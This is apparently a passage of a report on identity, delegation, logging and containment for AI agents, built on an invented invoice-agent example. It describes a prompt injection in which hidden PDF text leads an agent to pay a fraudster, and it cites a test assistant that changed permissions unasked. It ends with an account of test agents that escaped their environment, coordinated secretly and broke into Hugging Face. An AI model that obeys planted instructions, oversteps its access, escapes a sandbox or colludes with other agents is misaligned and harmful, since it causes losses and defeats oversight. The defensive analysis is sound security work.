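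A log with two names shows that the agent was working for Ben, but not that Ben wanted this payment. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, which nobody had told it to do. A log with two names would still have listed the tester as the person the assistant was acting for.

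The article recommends recording the user's confirmation of one exact action. In its example, an employee called Emily asks for access to a dashboard, and the agent shows her the request it is about to submit. When she agrees, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and permission to submit a single request for viewing access. The receiving system accepts only one submission, which must match the record. For riskier actions, Emily must confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on her own device). With a similar record for the €8,000, the company would know whether Ben had approved paying that amount to that supplier.

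Ana's actual arrangement is worse, because the accounting log records every payment under her name. If Ben had the only open session in the no-code builder when the payment went through, he probably requested it. If another colleague, Dara, also had a session open, the session times may not show which of them made the request. Obsidian Security reports that agent platforms record who used an agent inconsistently, and almost never record what data the agent accessed across several platforms. It also says the audit trail should show whether the user's own permissions justified the action. Here, that would reveal that Ben had got a payment approved that he couldn't approve himself.

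Giving the agent its own account makes it much easier to find Carla, because every payment in the log leads to the right inventory entry. But the payments now depend on a decision by whoever approved the account, perhaps a year earlier, rather than on any user's authority. The requester's name is also still missing from the log.

The advantage also disappears if the account isn't the agent's own. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team running a purchasing agent on an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's spending rules and changes the agent made to suppliers' bank details. The evidence is chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which explains the events by itself. If older software still used the same account, the investigators couldn't even be sure which entries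 came from the agent.

Thakker would let an agent run under its own identity alone when it does a job for the business, but not when it does a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works on every customer's tickets and belongs to no particular employee, so it can run under its own identity. An agent that changes a company's servers usually does so for an engineer, so its requests should include that engineer's identity. The invoice agent does both kinds of work: its nightly matching is a job for the business, with no requester to record, while "pay this supplier today" is a task for Ben.

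Attribution is much harder when several people instruct an agent in one conversation, or when its memory carries instructions from one user's session into another's. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals (the people or organisations it represents) within a single task. Say Dara tells the invoice agent on Monday to stop holding back invoices that lack a purchase order number, and the agent saves the instruction in its memory. On Thursday, Ben asks it to clear the week's invoices. The session record contains only Ben's name, although Dara's instruction also affected what the agent paid. To find her, the company would need the agent's memory to record who wrote each entry and when.

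The trail can also break between agents. For example, the invoice agent might hand approved invoices to a payment agent, which calls the accounting system. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the access-control vendor Permit.io, the service at the end of such a chain often receives only the nearest agent's credential. The accounting log would then identify only the payment agent, which might work for a dozen other agents. An investigator could follow the trail back through each agent's log, but one missing log might break it.

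### How OAuth token exchange works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) is an extension of OAuth that lets software trade one token for another with different contents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, approved it in January 2020. It wasn't written for AI agents, but it gives a token separate fields for the user and the software.

If Ana's company used it for the invoice agent, a payment for Ben would go like this:

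1. Ben signs in to the builder, which receives a token for his account. This is the subject token, and Ben is the subject, the party on whose behalf the agent makes the request.
2. The agent presents a credential of its own, the actor token. The agent is the actor, the party doing the work.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the company's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It asks for a new token that works only with the accounting system and only for creating payments.
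4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ben.
5. The server issues a token containing both names, and the agent presents it to the accounting system, which can check the permissions of each and log them both.

The actor token is optional. An agent that leaves it out can receive a token that makes the request look as though it came from Ben himself, which the standard calls impersonation. In what the standard calls delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and openly represents Ben. Descope, which sells login software, explains that delegation requires the actor token. So even if a vendor says its product "supports token exchange", the logs may not separate people from agents.

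In a chain, each agent can exchange the token it received for a new one. After the invoice agent hands the work to the payment agent, the main part of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "ben",
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" field (for "audience") identifies the system that should accept the token. The first "sub" field identifies the subject, Ben. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, the payment agent, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost layer.

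The standard requires the accounting system to use only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the history are included only for information. Suppose the company lets the payment agent pay up to €50,000 and the invoice agent only €5,000. If the invoice agent passes on an invoice for €8,000, the accounting system receives a request from the payment agent for Ben, and the standard doesn't allow it to refuse on the grounds that the invoice agent appears earlier in the history. The lower limit has to be enforced before the request reaches the accounting system, either in the payment agent or in the authorisation server.

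This rule is reasonable because the nested entries prove little. The authorisation server normally signs the token as a whole, but the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. The history is therefore only as reliable as the server that assembled it, though an investigator can still use it as a lead.

Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* warns that the standard doesn't define some of the details needed for a secure exchange, which leaves them to whoever installs it. The decision in step 4 may be the most important part of the process, and two companies could make it by quite different rules while both following the standard. Descope adds that exchanging a token doesn't cancel the original. If Ben's original token can approve payments and the agent still has a copy, the agent can use it instead of the narrow token, and the log would then contain only Ben's name.

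### Proposals to extend it to agents

Several groups have proposed ways to make the chain more trustworthy, but none of the proposals is a standard yet. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after about six months unless someone renews them.

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but doesn't define how to preserve or check the path across several exchanges. To address this, they propose six ways of handling a chain. A company could disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, and the recipient could either accept the chain as declared or receive one it can verify. Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, published their latest version in June, and it expires on 17 December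 2026.

The proposal lets each company choose how much to disclose. A company may not want a supplier to learn which agents it runs internally, but a supplier that receives only the current actor's identity can't trace a bad order beyond that agent without the company's help.

Different kinds of token have no common way to represent an actor or to record whether it is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one format for all of them. The format can also keep the cryptographic keys of earlier actors as history, but according to McGuinness, the receiving system enforces only the key of whoever is presenting the token now. A shared format would make logs from different products much easier to compare, which Ana's company would need if its builder and its accounting system came from different suppliers.

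*Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026) proposes that every chain start from an identified human, so that a recipient can tell whether an agent is acting within its authority and how its actions relate to a responsible person. It describes a model but does not specify a protocol.

These proposals should help most with chains of agents. They help much less when one agent acts for several users, as with Ben and Dara. Both token proposals build on the "act" field, which can list many agents, but the token still has only one subject. If that subject is Ben, a token passed through ten agents still identifies him as the only user, even if Dara gave half the instructions.

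### One payment with three instructions behind it

Suppose the agent receives an instruction from a fraudster as well as Dara's Monday instruction and Ben's Thursday request. One of the week's invoices is a PDF containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay €8,000 to a supplier that isn't in any purchase order. The agent, still running on Ana's old grant, makes the payment.

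Ben requested the work by typing the instruction that started the agent, but he had never heard of this supplier. Ana provided the authority, but she did not know that anyone was clearing invoices on Thursday. The hidden text caused the payment, because the agent would otherwise have had no reason to make it. Dara's instruction also contributed, because the agent would normally have held back an invoice with no purchase order number.

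As with South's proposal, a token issued on Ana's grant would name Ana and the agent but not Ben. If the company added a field for the person typing, the token could record both Ben and Ana, but it would have no entry for the PDF. The accounting system's log would not identify the fraudster either, because it records who was entitled to make the request and the fraudster never had an account.

Better tokens could make an innocent person look worse. If every colleague had to sign in, Ben would appear as both the requester and the authority for a fraudulent payment. Mishra and Sharad's delegation records have the same limit. Anyone investigating a payment should see the names in the token as well as the documents the agent read.

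Booth and colleagues list tracking the provenance of prompts and data inputs among the areas their NIST project might explore. For the invoice agent, that would mean storing each instruction with its source: Ben's message, Dara's entry in the memory and the text of every PDF. The investigator would then have a list of possible causes, but couldn't tell from it which ones mattered, because everything on the list reached the model and most of it was harmless.

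To find out, the company could copy the agent into a test environment with the same model, memory and documents, then run it with everything present and with one item missing at a time. Each version needs several runs because a model can respond differently to identical input. Suppose the copy makes the payment in 19 of 20 runs when everything is present, in none of 20 without the hidden text, and in 2 of 20 without Dara's instruction. The hidden text was then necessary, at least in this test, and Dara's instruction made the payment far more likely. The test works only if the company kept the exact inputs and the vendor still offers the same version of the model. Asking the agent why it paid is quicker but gives much weaker evidence, since the model may generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened.

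Even a convincing test doesn't determine who should answer for the loss. Dara had a sensible reason to relax a rule that was delaying suppliers. Carla owns the agent, so she seems the right person to explain why it can pay a new supplier based on a PDF, unless nobody told her that it could. The law may not settle the question quickly either. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* describes an October conference session where panellists discussed existing delegation law, which courts and legislators developed for human representatives such as estate agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the panel, welcomed the industry's work on evidence but thought long-term trust would need regulation.

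### The confused deputy

The invoice agent becomes a confused deputy when Ben uses it to approve a payment that he can't approve himself. The accounting system checks the agent's permissions but not Ben's.

The obvious fix is Thakker's rule, under which an agent doing a task for someone can do only what the agent and that person are both allowed to do. Ben's request to approve the payment would fail, and the log would show who made it.

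The hidden text in the PDF is harder to deal with because it reaches the agent during a task that Ben did request. The fraudster can therefore use the agent to do anything that both Ben and the agent are allowed to do. If Ana had made Thursday's request instead, both checks would have passed and the money would have gone. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports NIST's view that stopping a confused deputy takes four measures together. Delegation attaches Ben's identity to the request. Least privilege keeps the combined permissions small. Separating what the agent may do from what it decides to try prevents the PDF from changing the rules, and deterministic access decisions (fixed rules that give the same answer every time) prevent persuasive wording from affecting the result.

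Security products can become confused deputies. Thakker gives the example of a proxy that adds credentials to requests, the kind the NCSC suggests. If the proxy adds credentials to every request, a hijacked agent can use them without stealing them. If all the company's agents share one credential behind the proxy, they also look identical in the log. Thakker would give each agent its own identity at the proxy and limit the destinations it can reach.

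A confirmation like Emily's would catch the €8,000 payment if Ben read the supplier's name before approving it. But if the agent handled 200 invoices a week, Ben would have to approve each one, and he might well stop reading them within days. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until they approve one without thinking. It warns that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide, because the record shows a decision that nobody actually made. For invoices, a sensible compromise would be to require approval only for new suppliers and unusually large amounts. The fraudster's supplier was new, so Ben would have seen that request among perhaps three that week.

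### Combining several people's permissions

If a shared agent can't determine who is asking, the company has to choose one set of permissions for it. It could limit the agent to what all its users may do, or let it do anything that at least one of them may do. Take three users and four permissions:

| User | Permissions | Loses under "all users" | Gains under "any user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read orders, create payments, approve payments | Create and approve payments | Change bank details |
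| Ben | Read orders, create payments | Create payments | Approve payments, change bank details |
| Dara | Read orders, change bank details | Change bank details | Create and approve payments |

Written as sets, with *A*, *B* and *D* for the three users' permissions, the cautious choice is the intersection:

*A* ∩ *B* ∩ *D* = {read orders}

The generous choice is the union:

*A* ∪ *B* ∪ *D* = {read orders, create payments, approve payments, change bank details}

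Limiting the agent to the intersection of its users' permissions is safe but almost useless, because an agent that can only read orders can't do the job Ana built it for. Granting it the union gives every user new powers and creates a combination of permissions that nobody at the company holds. With all four permissions, the agent could change a supplier's bank details, create a payment to the new account and approve it. Companies split these powers between people to prevent that kind of fraud, but anyone on the team could use all of them through the agent.

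Both problems get worse as the team grows. If each person independently has an 80% chance of holding a given permission, two people both hold it 64% of the time, and at least one holds it 96% of the time. For six people, the figures are 26% and more than 99.9%. People on the same team tend to have similar permissions, so the set of permissions they all share would usually shrink more slowly, but one newcomer with little access could make the agent unusable for the whole team.

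In Ana's actual arrangement, which uses neither rule, the agent has her permissions whoever is asking. Ben therefore gains the power to approve payments, and Dara gains the power to both create and approve them.

Checking each request separately is better than all of these. The agent can then use only the permissions that the person making the request also has. If the agent may read orders, create payments and approve them, it can read and create for Ben but only read for Dara. Nobody gains a power they lacked, and Dara's limited access doesn't affect Ben. However, the company needs to know who is making each request, and shared agents often don't record this.

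It also assumes one requester at a time. Thursday's payment drew on instructions from both Ben and Dara. If the agent may do only what every contributor may do, Dara's entry in the memory prevents it from creating any payment, even though she was only trying to speed things up. If Ben's permission is enough, Dara can influence payments that she isn't allowed to make. If the first rule also counted the PDF as a contributor, the agent could do nothing after reading its first invoice, because the invoice comes from an outsider with no permissions. A usable system has to let documents supply facts, such as an amount, but not instructions, and models don't reliably keep the two apart.

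The company should check the requester's permissions before an agent takes an action such as making a payment, but when the agent shares information, the company should check the permissions of everyone who will see it. If Ana asks a question in a group chat with Dara and the agent answers there, it should use only records that both of them may open. The same limit applies to anything the agent saves in a shared memory, since it might later repeat the information to Dara.

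Combining records can also reveal something that none of them reveals separately. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether users are authorised to see the combined answer. Suppose Ben may see each team's total pay and, in another system, the number of people on each team. If the agent combines these for a team of one, Ben learns a colleague's salary. Every access check would pass, and the log would contain two permitted reads by Ben.

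### NIST's questions and what followed

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the industry how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a user, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action. They also asked how to log an agent's actions and intent so that tampering is detectable, and how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having authorised something. The paper's question about aggregated data comes closest to addressing an agent that serves a group.

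Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. One came from SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software. Its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identity for attribution and separate permissions that expire with the task. It also recommends that every action be traceable through a chain of delegation to a responsible legal person, and that an agent's request to a human approver for more access make sense to someone who reads it later without the surrounding conversation. The last suggestion would suit Ana's company, because an auditor could understand "pay €8,000 to a new supplier with no purchase order" much more easily than "continue?".

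SpruceID says that OAuth and related standards don't fully handle chains of delegation. It prefers digitally signed credentials that an agent can take from one organisation to another, and it sells the infrastructure for them. The chain in its approach may end at an organisation instead of a human, because a company is also a legal person. This would help an outside victim work out which company to contact, but it wouldn't help Ana's company decide whether Ben or Dara is responsible.

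Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told the October conference that more respondents favoured adapting them. NIST also favoured this approach in its August post, and recommended giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. It also mentioned Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents and help narrow the permissions at each step.

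NIST has since released a summary of the comments, and NCCoE now accepts feedback with no deadline. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), whose ten principles include the advice on confused deputies. Biometric Update reports that, under these principles, an agent should have an identity that is separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and should leave a record it cannot alter.

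"Whoever launched it" is clear enough when an engineer starts a coding agent. For the invoice agent, it could mean Ana, who built it, or Ben, who started it on Thursday. Neither of them wrote the instruction that cost the company €8,000. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. A shared agent with a shared memory would be a useful test case, because the designers would have to decide what to record when more than one person requests a payment.

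## How inventory and ownership affect the damage a compromised agent can do

The fraudster gained €8,000 by getting the invoice agent to read one PDF. An attacker who kept control of the agent could take far more, depending on what the agent can access and how long the company takes to stop it.

### What a compromised agent can reach

An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or disrupt if compromised, directly or through other systems. Researchers often calculate it from a graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows. *SoK* (2025) describes an approach that counts every resource an account can access in a graph of permissions.

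Indirect access matters too. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), which is about ordinary computer networks, starts with the machines an intruder already controls. It follows the links from those machines to user accounts, and from the accounts to more machines, until nothing new turns up. The same idea works for agents. If an arrow from *u* to *v* means that whoever controls *u* can use or influence *v*, the blast radius of agent *a* is

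*B*(*a*) = {*v* : a path of arrows leads from *a* to *v*}.

Some of these arrows are easy to miss. An agent may come across a credential while it works, such as a key in an old email. *D2M* (2020) cites earlier research which found that intruders spread less easily when a machine stores fewer credentials. Other agents may also trust what the compromised agent tells them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a compromised agent can send another agent a request worded to look authorised. The second agent, which has not itself been broken into, then acts on the request with its own legitimate permissions.

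Here is an invented graph for the invoice agent:

| From | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Invoice emails | Ana's grant to read her mail |
| Invoice agent | Ana's other emails | The same grant |
| Invoice agent | Purchase orders | Ana's grant for the accounting system |
| Invoice agent | Payments | The same grant |
| Invoice agent | Cash agent | It acts on the invoice agent's weekly summary |
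| Ana's other emails | Supplier database key | A colleague emailed it to her last year |
| Supplier database key | Supplier database | The key lets its holder change bank details |
| Cash agent | Transfers between company accounts | The cash agent's own permission |

The agent's inventory entry lists two connected systems, but an attacker who controlled the agent could reach eight things. The agent needs only the invoice emails, so its permission to read Ana's other mail is excessive. Removing that permission would also cut off the attacker's access to the key and the supplier database, reducing the number of things within reach from eight to five.

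The inventory would help a reviewer notice the problem, because an agent that matches invoices has no obvious need for a whole mailbox. But it wouldn't reveal the key in the old email, and someone would still have to change the grant. The count is also a crude measure of danger, because the five remaining items include payments, which are probably what a thief wants most.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and each agent a budget that its actions use up. It proves that if agents never pass on more permissions or budget than they have, a sub-agent's blast radius can't exceed that of the agent that started it. This is a useful limit on delegated permissions, but it wouldn't stop the invoice agent from misleading the cash agent, which already has its own permission to transfer money.

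Trust between agents can make a big difference in a large company. The paper on financial stability models a compromise that spreads through both kinds of link. Suppose each compromised agent has technical links, such as shared credentials, to an average of four others and takes over each with a probability of 20%. It then compromises 0.8 more agents on average, and the attack usually dies out after about five in total. Now suppose it can also send messages to four others, each of which obeys with a probability of 10%. The average rises to *R* = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. In a large random network, the share of agents that a major outbreak reaches is the positive solution of

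*s* = 1 − e^(−*Rs*),

which is about 31%. The chance that one compromised agent starts such an outbreak is also about 31%. In a company with 1,000 agents, the attack could therefore reach about 310 of them instead of five. Real links aren't random, so the figures are only illustrative, but an inventory that left out which agents trust each other would miss the reason for the jump.

### How long the damage lasts

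A simple estimate of the damage multiplies the rate of harm by the time the attacker has:

*D* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

Here *r* is the harm per hour, *t*₁ is the time until someone notices, *t*₂ is the time to identify the agent and its owner, and *t*₃ is the time to revoke the agent's access.

Suppose an attacker makes the invoice agent pay €8,000 to a fake supplier every four hours, which is €2,000 an hour. The company notices after 48 hours, takes 10 hours to work out which agent is responsible and who owns it, and needs another 2 hours to cut it off. It loses €2,000 × 60 = €120,000. Different measures would change that figure as follows:

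| Measure | Harm per hour | Notice | Identify | Revoke | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | 48 h | 10 h | 2 h | €120,000 |
| Accurate inventory with an owner | €2,000 | 48 h | 1 h | 2 h | €102,000 |
| Payment limit of €4,000 | €1,000 | 48 h | 10 h | 2 h | €60,000 |
| Alert for new suppliers | €2,000 | 12 h | 10 h | 2 h | €48,000 |
| Alert and inventory | €2,000 | 12 h | 1 h | 2 h | €30,000 |

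The payment limit helps this much only if the attacker doesn't start making payments twice as often. The inventory saves €18,000 with or without the alert, which is 15% of the loss without the alert and 37.5% of the loss with it. So an inventory prevents a larger share of the loss at a company that already detects attacks quickly. If the company noticed the attack after one hour but then spent three days looking for the agent, a good inventory would prevent about 95% of the loss.

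Published estimates don't show which case is more typical. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports that organisations expect to take an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week to contain and remediate the incident. An inventory could save a lot of that time, but the estimate doesn't separate time spent finding the agent from time spent cleaning up.

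The formula also applies only if harm accumulates steadily. If an attacker can copy the supplier database in ten minutes, the damage is done long before anyone phones Carla. The inventory could have helped only if someone had used it beforehand to identify and remove the agent's access to the database.

*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that reads a ticket containing a hidden instruction to look up another customer's details. The agent can obey because its token covers the entire customer table. A team had copied the token's permissions from an existing role for a two-week pilot, and nobody narrowed them afterwards. An inventory entry listing the agent's purpose and permissions would make the mismatch between them obvious to anyone who read it.

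Agents also work fast enough to make many unauthorised calls during a short delay in revoking their credentials. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time step and keeps using its credential after the company has revoked it. If the credential remained valid for 60 steps, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls. If the company sent the revocation immediately but it took five steps to arrive, the agent made 500. A credential that allowed only 50 calls before the agent had to request a new one limited the total to 50, however fast the agent worked. Parakhin, who works at Okta, had already derived these limits mathematically, so the simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic.

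South also suggests limiting the number of operations. But the limit helps only after the company has revoked the agent's access, because until then a hijacked agent can request another 50 calls. Expiring credentials have the same weakness, because a hijacked agent can keep renewing its own, although a copied credential soon becomes useless to a thief. For the invoice agent, limiting the money would make more sense than limiting the number of calls, since 50 payments of €8,000 would come to €400,000.

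If the invoice agent has passed some of its authority to other agents in tokens that work offline, revoking its access may not immediately stop those agents either. South recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets systems notify each other of revocations in near real time.

### When the logs look legitimate

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker hijacks a procurement agent. The organisation reviews the agent's broad access only once, when it deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to trust the agent's outputs. The attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and starts changing contracts and approving payments. No alert goes off, and each log entry shows a trusted agent doing something it has permission to do.

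At this stage, even a perfect inventory wouldn't help much. The entry would show that the agent may approve payments, and the agent's owner would confirm that this is its job. Someone would have to notice that a contract made no business sense or that a supplier had delivered nothing. The owner may be the best person to notice, but only if they regularly look at what the agent has done.

If the owner had compared the agent's permissions with its purpose every few months, they might have removed its power to change contracts, which could have limited the damage. With a record of which agents relied on its outputs, investigators would also have known where else to look. The agencies recommend isolating agents from one another and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Both measures would work even if nobody had noticed the compromise, although a person can still approve a bad payment.

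### Shared credentials and the cost of a shutdown

When a company suspects that an agent is compromised, it needs to stop that agent without stopping everything else, which is difficult if agents share credentials. Suppose the invoice agent and 11 others use one key for the accounting system. The log shows when the key was used but not which agent used it, and revoking the key stops all 12.

The team then has to decide whether to revoke the key immediately or look for the right agent first. Suppose each healthy agent's absence costs €300 an hour and it takes four hours to issue new keys. Revoking the shared key would cost

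11 × €300 × 4 = €13,200.

The fraud costs €2,000 an hour, so the shutdown costs as much as 6.6 more hours of fraud. If the team expects the search to take longer than that, it should revoke the key immediately. If each agent had its own credential, the company could identify the compromised agent from the log and stop only that one.

The team can make this calculation only if it knows which agents use the key. Rivaro's *Agent Management*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a search that lists the agents that would break if a company revoked a given asset, with each agent's owner and the time the agent last used the asset. Rivaro calls this "blast radius" too, although it measures the damage from the company's own response.

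Carla could improve the estimate of how much a shutdown would disrupt work, because she knows what is waiting in the current batch and whether anyone would need the agent over a weekend. She can also order the shutdown. An analyst with standing authority to suspend agents could do that too, but would have to guess at the disruption. Baron argues that unclear ownership can delay containment, but the survey behind this view did not measure such delays.

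In that survey, organisations most often cut off an agent's access by disabling its identity or revoking its active session tokens (49% each), and 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 33% could remove or change its access policies in real time, and 7% had no clear method. If several agents share an identity, disabling it cuts off all of them.

Even stopping the right agent may not be enough, because other agents may already have read its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart home. One agent planned a schedule for devices, an assistant used the schedule to control a lamp and answer questions, and an unrelated agent ran two other devices. The researchers put a faulty entry in the schedule and compared several ways of responding to it.

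When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, an average of 13 faulty lamp commands followed despite the block, the same number as with no response. Blocking every device command stopped the faulty commands, but it also stopped the unrelated agent.

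The researchers' system, Airlock, records what each agent has read and uses that record to decide what to stop. After the late alert, it blocked all the faulty lamp commands and left the unrelated agent running. In one mode, it also let the assistant keep answering questions, though most of the answers still relied on the faulty schedule. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team protected the lamp equally well in this case and also spared the unrelated agent. The benefit of Airlock's more precise response therefore depends on how much healthy work the team is doing.

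An ordinary inventory doesn't record what each agent has read. Airlock does, but only for agents that send their messages and actions through its software, so it can't contain a shadow agent outside the system. It raises alerts when an agent oversteps its permissions or resource limits, but relies on other tools to detect suspicious content. Shared credentials can create unintended connections, as when OpenAI's agents used them to exchange messages before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

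### A proposed maturity model

In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published on its website Borah's five-stage model for managing agents' identities. Borah works for Akto, which sells agent discovery. The model is a proposal and includes no data from companies that have followed it.

| Stage | What the company has | Borah's rating of the blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Untracked | No inventory, and permanent credentials with inherited permissions | Critical |
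| 2. Discovered | A list of agent identities, which goes out of date | High |
| 3. Contextualized | An owner, a purpose and measured permissions for each identity | Medium |
| 4. Right-sized | Minimum permissions, expiring credentials and real-time revocation | Low |
| 5. Governed | The same controls, applied automatically to each new agent | Minimal |

The blast radius rating falls from "critical" to "high" at stage 2, but Borah says exposure is unchanged because the agents still have the same permissions. Stage 3 should make it much quicker to identify an agent and its owner, but it reduces exposure only if reviewers remove the excess permissions they find. The model's first certain reduction comes at stage 4.

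Borah treats the stages as cumulative, so a company should know its agents before it restricts them. That order is reasonable for setting each agent's permissions individually. But Ana's company, while still at stage 1, could stop the accounting system from accepting approvals by any identifiable agent, which would reduce the damage that undiscovered agents could do if compromised.

Borah also wants companies to judge their progress by how long a credential remains usable after it is compromised, instead of by the share of agents in the inventory. This is a better measure because a company can have a complete inventory and still take weeks to revoke a key.

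But Borah goes too far in arguing that this time can't be short unless discovery is current, ownership is known and scope is limited. A stolen token that expires after ten minutes becomes useless even if nobody knows which agent it belonged to. The measure also leaves out how much an attacker can do in those ten minutes. Borah recommends practising revocation, which is good advice, but a drill that starts with a known credential doesn't measure how long it takes to detect the compromise or find the agent.

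### Evidence on containment speed

Okta's survey of security executives provides the closest evidence that better-organised companies contain agents faster. Among companies that rated their own governance as "advanced", 50% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. Among those that gave themselves the lowest rating, "reactive", 18% could not identify or stop such an agent, compared with 5% overall.

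Okta's definition of "advanced" includes automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring. Companies with those controls would probably be faster whatever the state of their inventories. The executives also rated their own companies, and Okta sells the kind of product the results favour. The survey does show that visibility alone doesn't reassure people. Of the executives fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access.

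In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 58% said detection and response took five hours or longer. The published summary doesn't compare response times between organisations with many owned agents and those with few.

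Figures for identity attacks in general suggest that finding the right account isn't always the main delay. SANS (2026), a security training and research organisation, reports that 68% of organisations detect such attacks within 24 hours and 55% contain them within that time, or about four fifths of those that detect them within a day. This may not hold for AI agents, which may be harder to trace, especially when they share accounts.

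IBM's annual study of data breaches has the advantage of covering real incidents, rather than what executives think they could do. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents in the latest study, more than double the previous year's share. This strengthens the case for looking for shadow AI, but doesn't show how much faster an inventory would have contained those incidents. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports average savings of $1.93 million per breach from using AI and automation in security, but gives no similar comparison for agent inventories.

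None of these studies compares containment times at otherwise similar organisations with and without an inventory. A useful study would record, for each incident, whether the inventory already listed the agent, whether it named the right owner and how long each stage of the response took. It would also have to account for access controls, because companies that keep careful inventories probably restrict their agents more carefully.

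### The inventory as a target

An inventory would also be useful to an attacker because it shows which agents can approve payments, which systems they connect to and which agents have no owner watching them. Security agencies from seven countries have addressed the same problem with industrial equipment. UK NCSC's *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* explains how organisations can keep a central record of these systems. SecurityWeek reports that, under the guidance, organisations should work out what the record would be worth to an attacker and protect it accordingly.

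The systems that manage agents can also give an attacker access directly. An administrator role in Microsoft Entra was supposed to control only agents' identities. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the security company Silverfort, describes how someone with that role could become the owner of an unrelated application's account, add a new credential and log in as the application. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April, according to Hackread's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Flaw Enabled Tenant Takeover via Privilege Escalation*.

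The flaw was dangerous because an owner in Entra can add credentials to the account. If the platform at Ana's company gave owners the same power, someone who could edit an agent's owner field could take over the agent. Anyone who could edit a registry might also approve their own agent, or remove the invoice agent and halt payments. The company should therefore keep passwords and keys out of the inventory, restrict who can read it, and require a second person to approve changes to owners or permissions.

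## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, which show when each company noticed the agents, when it learned whose they were, and how long it took to stop them.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products to see the models' full abilities. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent research organisation METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the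 attack. METR estimates that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents got in by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and using credentials left exposed on the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). They also downloaded four private code repositories, and no person had told them to do any of this.

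### What each company knew and did

| Date | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no shutdown |
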